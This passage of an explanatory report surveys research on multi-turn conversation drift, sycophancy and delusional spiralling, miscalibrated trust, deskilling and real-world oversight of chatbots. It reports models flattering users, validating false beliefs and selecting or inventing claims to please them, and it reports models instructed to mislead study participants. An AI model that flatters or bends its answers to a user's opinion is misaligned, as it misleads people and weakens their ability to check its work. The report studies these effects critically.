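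A better test is to compare answers with and without the edit. The log-file experiment did this with a control edit that changed only capital letters. A user can run the question several times each way. If the answers are the same both ways, or vary as much without the edit as with it, the edit probably made no difference.

### When steering lowers the risk

Whether steering helps on balance depends on the edits people make and on which of them the model follows. Let p be the model's accuracy without steering. Let c be the share of wrong answers for which the user makes a correct edit, and f the share of those edits that repair the answer. Let h be the share of right answers for which the user makes a harmful edit, and g the share of those edits that spoil the answer. Then:

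Change in accuracy = (1 − p)cf − phg

Suppose people edited wherever they saw an error, and that this meant editing 69% of flawed reasoning and 15.5% of sound reasoning, the rates Park and colleagues found for contradictions. If every edit to flawed reasoning repaired the answer and every edit to sound reasoning spoiled it (f = g = 1), steering would raise accuracy only if the model was right less than about 82% of the time. If the model recovered from nine out of ten harmful edits (g = 0.1), the threshold would rise to about 98%. These assumptions are crude, since noticing an error is easier than correcting it, but they show that the effect of steering depends heavily on the model's ability to reject bad edits without also rejecting good ones.

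One way to reduce the danger is to ask the model to check its reasoning instead of dictating a conclusion. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, adding the word "Wait" after a disruption usually made models somewhat more likely to recover on logic problems. The gain reached 20 percentage points when the reasoning had strayed onto an unrelated topic early. *VERS* (2026) similarly prompted a model to reconsider, but without changing the trace. It edited a written description of the model's internal state and converted the edit back into that state. The share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%, though this test did not measure whether the answers improved.

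Steering is most likely to lower risk when the user supplies a fact that the model lacks and can identify its source, as with the clause about recorded post. Preferences are also the user's to decide, so the shop owner can rightly tell the model that she would pay more to avoid a long contract. Her wish that an email should be enough is different, because the supplier will apply the contract regardless of what she deletes from the trace.

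## How errors and beliefs grow within a long conversation

In a conversation, a model draws on the user's earlier messages and its own earlier answers. Over many turns, this can cause drift, a gradual departure from the truth or from the user's goal that can't be seen in any single turn. Suppose the shop owner with the card terminals exchanges twenty messages with a model about leaving her contract. Each reply may follow sensibly from the one before, but the last may still be a well-written cancellation email that has no legal effect.

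A long conversation can drift because the model loses track of the task or builds on its own early mistake, because it shifts towards the user's opinion (sycophancy), or because the user's beliefs change and shape the next question. Showing the model's reasoning gives little protection against any of these. The reasoning behind a reply can be sound and still rest on an assumption from ten messages earlier. Young's tests also showed that reasoning traces often leave out the influence of the model's own earlier answers.

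### When the model loses track

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiment on this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 single-message tasks into pieces, and a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one school mathematics problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

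On average, the 15 models lost 39% of their single-message score when the pieces arrived one at a time. They lost only about 5% when the same pieces came as a list in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models mainly became less consistent. A model's better runs on a task were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it.

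Reasoning did not help. OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length. The two reasoning models wrote answers about a third longer than the other models. Laban and colleagues found that longer answers tend to contain more assumptions, which the model can later confuse with the user's requirements.

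Newer models do better, but the problem remains. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used more varied conversations, in which simulated users twice added details, twice revised earlier ones and twice switched to a related task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models completed from a single message and at the end of such a conversation.

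| | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 → 80.5 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 96.5 → 79.5 |
| Database queries | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 | 75 → 68 |
| Web research | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 | 55 → 52 |
| Software repair | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 | 86 → 72 |

There were only 50 software tasks, so GPT 5.5's drop there amounts to three tasks. In mathematics, switching tasks hurt performance the most. GPT 5.5 still solved 96% of the problems when users only added details, but 87.5% when they only switched tasks.

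Ideas that the user has already rejected can also cause errors. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. Splitting the tasks over several turns lowered average accuracy from 92% to 55%. When the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell by a further eight points, although the task was the same. In one problem, a worker earns $0.80 per task. The user suggested $0.90 and then withdrew it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90. Across ten models, about 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected idea.

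The size of the overall drop is less certain than the effect of rejected ideas. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on the split database tasks, although they differ greatly in strength, so the test's design may have lowered all their scores. In programming, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96% to 93%.

These results also matter for steering, because a correction changes the plan mid-conversation. Even within a single message, models scored almost six points lower when the user stated a requirement, proposed a replacement and accepted it than when the user stated only the final requirement. The shop owner would therefore do better to rewrite her request than to add "actually, not by email" at the end.

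Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much of the damage comes from the model's own words by replaying finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average final score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the result. This suggests that a single reply can derail a conversation, but the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements may be luck. The small gain from replacing every reply suggests that models also have trouble combining scattered details, though this removed correct work as well as mistakes.

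Simulated users follow a script, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' actual follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the second, though the follow-ups may have been harder.

Better training can reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer in a conversation as they would if they had received everything in one message. These models kept 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found at least one that lost almost no performance.

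### When the model bends towards the user

A model can keep track of everything the user has written and still give way to the user's opinion. *FIGS* (2026) measures this in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It uses 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which some validation is appropriate, so that a model can't score well just by being harsh. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Of the failures identified, 94% came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. Some of this is expected, since 90% of failures would come after the first reply if they were spread evenly over ten replies. The higher share among severe failures is better evidence that sycophancy builds up.

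Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic. It also made seven of them significantly more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe.

Tests of a model's first reply can also give the wrong impression of how it will behave later. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models reply at each point in real conversations, and used another model to check the replies for flattery and other undesirable behaviour. Grok 4.7, which had the lowest rate of violations, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening questions. Some rise is inevitable because a conversation offers more chances to fail, but the ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came fifth and sixth on opening questions but 11th and 14th in conversations, mainly because they became much more likely to flatter users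 and to speak as if they were human.

More turns do not always increase sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which examines the reasoning of models that answer questions about images, found that pressure over several turns made the reasoning more sycophantic on one dataset and less sycophantic on the others.

Agreement also affects the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports a live experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right, and about half a point lower for how likely they were to repair the relationship. The experiment measured their intentions, not whether they repaired it. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it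 again. These results suggest that users are unlikely to complain about sycophancy, because they tend to like it.

### When the user's belief shifts

A user can become convinced of a false claim even if each step in their reasoning seems sensible. Suppose a shop owner thinks there is a 50% chance that an email is enough to cancel her contract, when in fact it is not. She asks the model three times, in slightly different ways, and each time the answer is yes.

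The likelihood ratio determines how far each agreement should move her. It is how many times more likely the model is to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. This model would agree with anything she suggested, so the real ratio is 1 and its agreement is not evidence for the claim. But she assumes that it agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 4, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by 4 after each agreement.

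| Agreements so far | Her odds | Her belief | Belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4:1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 16:1 | 94% | 50% |
| 3 | 64:1 | 98% | 50% |

A model that is only sometimes sycophantic also misleads her. If it agreed automatically half the time and otherwise agreed with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, as she assumes, it would agree with 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones overall. Each independent agreement would then multiply her odds by 1.5, so three would justify raising her confidence from 50% to only 77%. Even with an honest model, three answers in one conversation are not independent, because the second and third build on the first.

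Her belief then changes what she writes. At 50% she might ask, "Does an email count as written notice?" At 98% she is more likely to skip that question and write, "Draft the cancellation email," though the model could still object.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) studies this feedback loop formally. Delusional spiralling means becoming highly confident in an outlandish belief through long conversations with a chatbot. One of the paper's examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was being sycophantic, but kept spiralling.

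In the simulation, the user starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds of four steps each.

1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes one side, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false claim.
3. The chatbot usually reports one of the facts at random. With probability π, it instead makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one.
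4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot picked a true fact at random.

Each reported fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. It almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). With an always sycophantic one (π = 1), half of the simulated users became convinced of the false claim and the other half of the truth, depending on the opinion they first stated. Even π = 0.1 raised the rate of spirals significantly. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that caused by false statements alone.

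The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they restricted the chatbot to true facts. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. Only 40% of facts support the false claim, but the chance that at least one of two facts supports it is 64%. Second, they made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how often. Spirals became much rarer but stayed above the impartial level when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the sycophancy was so obvious that she learned to ignore the chatbot. With both remedies, the rate still rose above the impartial level from π = 0.2, perhaps because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

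The first user in this model calculates perfectly but, like the shop owner, starts from a false assumption about the chatbot. The result for the user who knows about sycophancy is therefore more striking. The simulation involved no people, and its users could not consult anyone else or open a contract, so its rates do not estimate how often real users spiral. It does show that careful reasoning is not enough protection when all the evidence comes through a source that selects it to please the user.

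### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such patterns in actual use. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not one's own or acting against one's values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next, they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes.

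About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In 0.048% of conversations, the transcript contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, for example by sending a message the model had drafted and regretting it at once. The last two figures are probably too low, since people seldom return to a chat to report that it misled them.

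The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The conversations that could distort reality mostly followed the pattern in the simulation. Users looked for confirmation, the model gave it, and they built further claims on it. The model seldom invented facts outright. More often it validated what the user already believed, in some cases calling ordinary coincidences proof of surveillance. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew over time. When users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages, that potential more often stayed level. "Drift" therefore describes the conversations that could distort reality better than it describes the other two kinds.

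Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users may not yet know that the advice was bad when they rate it, and most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended. Training a model to earn immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

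### When long conversations correct errors instead

Long conversations also give people a chance to correct mistakes. In the Oxford medical experiment, some people whose first message was incomplete supplied more symptoms later. A user who asks one question and leaves has no chance to discover that the answer was wrong.

A simple model shows when a longer conversation becomes more or less likely to be wrong. Each turn has a chance e of introducing an error if the conversation is on track, and a chance r of correcting an existing error. If both stay constant, the probability that the conversation is wrong moves towards e / (e + r), whatever it was at the start. Suppose the first answer is wrong 30% of the time and e is 2%. If r is 20%, the probability of being wrong falls towards 9%, so talking longer helps. If r is also 2%, the probability rises towards 50%.

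These numbers are made up, and real rates don't stay constant. Drift tends to lower r as the conversation goes on. A user who is 98% sure has little reason to ask again, a sycophantic model is less likely to object, and every reply that repeats the mistake makes it look more settled.

The user and the model are most likely to correct an error when a turn brings in information independent of what they have already agreed, such as a contract clause or the result of running a program. The model also has to use this information, and repeating the whole request can help it do so. In tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 got 65% of database queries right when users switched tasks, 75% when every turn restated the user's current request in full, and 80% from a single message.

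Starting a new conversation can work better than repeating the request in the same one. GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the request was split across messages, 76.6% when a final message restated all the pieces, and 90.9% when a new conversation began with the same pieces in a list. The Decoder reports that the researchers advise having the model summarise all the requests, then starting a new chat with that summary. Users should check the summary first, since it could bring back an idea they have rejected.

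Starting a new chat does not change what the user believes. If the shop owner opens it with "An email is enough to cancel, isn't it?", she invites the same agreement as before. She would do better to paste the whole contract and ask how notice must arrive, without mentioning email. The answer is then evidence about the contract, because her question doesn't show which answer she hopes for.

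## What repeated use does to trust and skill

Users bring an opinion of the model from earlier chats into each new one, even though the model starts fresh. This trust affects how many answers they check. It protects them from the model's mistakes only if it matches how often the model is right and they still have the skill to check the answers they doubt.

### Whether people learn how reliable a model is

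Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half of the questions right.

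They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four chats, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The advisor was a language model with hidden instructions about which side to take. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. Only some participants learned the right answer after each chat.

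The table shows how many people the advisor won over in the fifth chat, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Their surest right answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
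| 3 (97 students) | Their surest right answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People relied less on an advisor that had misled them if they received feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't measurably change their reliance. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse advisor. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment, whereas Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy and assigned feedback at random in their third experiment, so their results are better evidence that feedback itself matters.

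The third experiment also shows that feedback can make people more vulnerable to a reliable advisor's mistakes. The advisor was always wrong in the fifth chat, whatever its record. Feedback reduced the share of people misled by the always-wrong advisor from 48% to 21%, but raised the share misled by the previously reliable one from 38% to 67%. It is reasonable to trust an advisor with a perfect record, but that record is little help in predicting which answer will be wrong.

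People who got no feedback still noticed some false answers. In the first four chats of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones (d′ of about 0.9). But noticing these errors did not make them suspicious of the advisor in general. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

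Even people who reached that conclusion did not always act on it. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them adopted its last answer. The advisor was following instructions to mislead them, but they considered honest mistakes about as likely.

### Human advisors and flattery

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all five chats, including those in which the advisor supported the answer the person already had, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. In the fifth chat, the advisor never supported the person's existing answer. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in that chat if it had always been right in the earlier chats, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the shares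 were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisors were ordinary participants who often did not know the answer, so this result does not show that people prefer a model to a human expert. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of chats, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A good record may have helped them less because their explanations were poor.

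In the first chat, before it had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes.

The researchers also had a model label the tactics used in all 3,563 chats. When the advisor's first message flattered the user, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for features of the user's opening message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so some other difference between the chats might explain the link. Still, the link is consistent with the finding that people trust sycophantic chatbots more.

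Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students in their early twenties, and nobody had anything to lose from a wrong answer. All five chats took place in one sitting. The models were also told to argue as persuasively as they could for assigned answers, whereas an ordinary model makes mistakes without being told to. The experiments can't show whether those mistakes are easier to spot, because the model may sound less sure, or harder, because it may treat its argument as sound and repeat it consistently.

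### Where work provides feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult models about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors themselves. Users therefore depend on something outside the conversation to expose mistakes, and some kinds of work provide this much more often than others.

| Kind of work | What the user can find out | What can stay hidden |
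|---|---|---|
| Code | Within seconds, whether it runs and passes its tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Proofs checked by a program | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant |
| Financial or career advice | Months later, how things turned out | Whether the advice was the cause |
| Business strategy | Perhaps a result after some years | How another strategy would have done |
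| Diagnosis | Sometimes, the result of a later test | Errors in patients who recover anyway or go elsewhere |

The feedback is also often one-sided. Someone who rejects good career advice may never find out that it was good. The shop owner with the card terminals learns in January that the email did not work, but this is only one result, it comes weeks later, and she may blame the supplier.

A few checks also reveal little about a good model, because it rarely makes mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who checks ten answers has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. She would need to check about 60 answers in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Those answers would have to resemble the ones she plans to rely on, since a perfect record on spreadsheet formulas is little evidence of accuracy on contracts.

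### Whether people learn less when a model helps

People can check an answer themselves only if they have the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning. Fifty-two programmers did two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. All of them could search the web, and half could also use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

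The programmers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a reported gap of 17%, and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the programmers without AI had more practice at it. They had a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

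| Way of using the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
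| Had it find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or skilled programmers may have chosen the better ways. But people in both the first and fourth rows let the assistant write the code, which suggests that what matters is whether people work to understand the result. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

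The experiment discussed in Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* found no significant difference in speed between people who used AI and those who didn't, and it measured what they learned about one library in about an hour. Goedecke observes that people treated the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber, but these results support a narrower conclusion.

A larger experiment in schools had a similar result. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a tutor version that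 gave hints designed with teachers' input.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practiced with a standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who used textbooks, but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Students with a tutor version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group, but did only about as well on the test.

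### Skill or willingness to try

A drop in performance after AI help could mean that people have learned less, or that they no longer want to make the effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants could use GPT-5 while working on problems, then lost access without warning. The others worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and nobody's pay depended on correct answers.

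| Final three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test beforehand to select participants. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

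In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they had still reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked.

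Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes. Their results could reflect a brief loss of motivation that passes by the next day, or the start of an effect that builds up over years of use.

### Whether experienced doctors lose a skill

People can lose a skill they already have, as well as fail to learn a new one. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the live video. These systems are not reasoning models and don't explain their marks, but they raise the same question about how daily work with AI affects people.

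Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

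The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill should have lowered that number too.

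A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
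| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI runs from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish estimate was a 31% drop in those odds.

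Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, a habit that might carry over to procedures without it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the system much, since it hadn't improved their detection rate. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also cite, found no decline in detection without AI, but the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden one.

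### From reliance to weaker checking

These findings are often combined into a loop in which reliance weakens skill, weaker skill makes checking less effective, and less effective checking leads to more reliance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The evidence varies from link to link.

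1. **People hand over work they would otherwise do.** Experiments have measured this directly. In the second fractions experiment, for example, most of the AI group used it mainly to get answers.
2. **Handing over the work weakens the skill.** The experiments with programmers and students measured this for new skills, over periods from minutes to a few lessons. For established skills, the colonoscopy studies disagree. Surveys link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys taken at a single moment do not establish a decline.
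3. **People with weaker skills catch fewer of the model's errors.** This is mostly an inference. Shen and Tamkin tested fault-finding in a quiz, not in the supervision of a model's work. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the solution were much better at judging the bare answer, but the groups were small. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to mislead, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.
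4. **People who catch fewer errors rely on the model more.** This is also an inference. Without feedback, reliance in the advisor experiments stayed high but did not clearly rise. Liu, Christian and colleagues propose another route to greater reliance: once people get used to instant answers, working alone feels harder, so they ask again sooner. They did not test this.

No study here follows the same people through the whole loop, from reliance to weaker skill to more reliance. Even if every link is real, reliance need not keep growing. Suppose each extra percentage point of reliance eventually causes *g* further points by weakening skill. If *g* is below 1, an initial rise of 10 points levels off at a total rise of 10 / (1 − *g*), which is about 14 points if *g* is 0.3 and 50 points if it is 0.8. Nobody has measured *g*, but it should be lower where outside feedback is good, because a failed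 test reveals an error even to a programmer who could not have found it by reading the code.

### Skills that people can safely give up

Losing a skill does not always make the work less safe. Few people can extract a square root by hand, but calculators have made arithmetic more reliable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people are often more capable with AI than they were before it, even if they may have become less capable without it. It also argues that much of the evidence from earlier technologies contradicts the fear of lost skills.

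A more accurate model can also make up for a decline in its user's ability to catch errors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and its user catches a fifth of the errors, 4% of all answers are accepted errors. If the user's skill fades until she catches only a tenth, but the model's error rate falls to 3%, that share drops to 2.7%. The share doesn't account for how serious the remaining errors are or what happens when the model is unavailable.

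Other skills can depend on the one that people give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues accept that a calculator can handle fractions, but argue that a child who never masters them will struggle to learn algebra. An adult who already knows algebra loses less by relying on the calculator. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but that people who supervise the code will still need to read it, find its faults and understand its design.

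The shop owner can safely forget how to count back three months from the end of a contract, because she can catch a mistake by checking a calendar. She would lose more if she stopped reading the contract, because the model can't account for a clause that she hasn't read and that isn't in its input.

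## How closely people supervise models in practice

The second premise of the case for visible reasoning is that people read what the interface shows them, since even those who can catch a model's mistakes will do so only if they look. Laboratory experiments test this poorly, because participants know that researchers are watching and have little else to do. Records of ordinary use are a better guide, but they only include what people typed or clicked and don't show whether people read what was on the screen. Even the large analyses of chatbot conversations don't record whether users opened the model's reasoning.

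### What people bring to a chatbot

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Anthropic had a model label each conversation according to the Stanford researchers' definitions. To protect users' privacy, the researchers received only totals for groups of similar conversations and did not read the conversations themselves. The sample excludes agent products such as Claude Code.

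Thirty-four percent of conversations had no task with clear stakes. The model sorted the rest into four levels by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm it would do.

| Stakes | Example | Share of tasks | User mainly reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Notes for oneself | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Documentation for one's own team | 24% | 49% |
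| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 52% |

The top two levels covered 56% of tasks, or about 37% of all conversations. Even a delicate client email counts as consequential, so most of these tasks were probably not dangerous. But about 8% of all conversations involved a high-stakes task, and the share was about 24% in legal and financial guidance.

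People mostly directed the work themselves. The model labelled 72% of conversations as led by the human with the AI assisting, and 18.2% as done by the AI with little or no human input. The second kind was most common for making presentations (58.7%) and rare for personal medical guidance (4.9%). But people can lead a conversation without checking the answers, for example by asking a chatbot one medical question after another and believing every reply. Participants in the Oxford medical experiment also chose what to ask, and most still failed to name a relevant condition.

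The share of users who mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. But users reworked output less often for high-stakes tasks than for consequential ones, where reworking was most common, and they critiqued it less often for high-stakes tasks than for operational ones. The share who asked for explanations or further detail rose from 11% for consequential tasks to 21% for high-stakes ones.

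When Shao and colleagues present this shift, they describe users as examining the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The data fit both readings. A person with a draft contract may ask questions to understand it before showing it to a lawyer, or because she doesn't know enough to change it. The mix of tasks could also explain part of the shift, since high-stakes conversations are more often about law and money, where people may want advice more than a text to edit.

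Users also differ by country. Among the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations, higher government scores on an AI readiness index correlated with more users trying to understand the output (0.54) and fewer using it directly (−0.46). The chatbot explained things about equally often everywhere. With so few countries, these correlations can't show what causes the difference.

### What people do when a conversation runs into trouble

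Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning something that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases, usually by leaving out necessary information, and the model alone caused 38.6%. Both contributed to the remaining 42.0%, for example when the model misread a vague request.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The next table gives the share of these attempts that ended productively, meaning they led to clarification, improvement or learning. The first three rows are specific tactics, and the last two are broad groups of tactics.

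| What the user did | Productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Probed for a misunderstanding, for example with a clarifying question | 67.1% |
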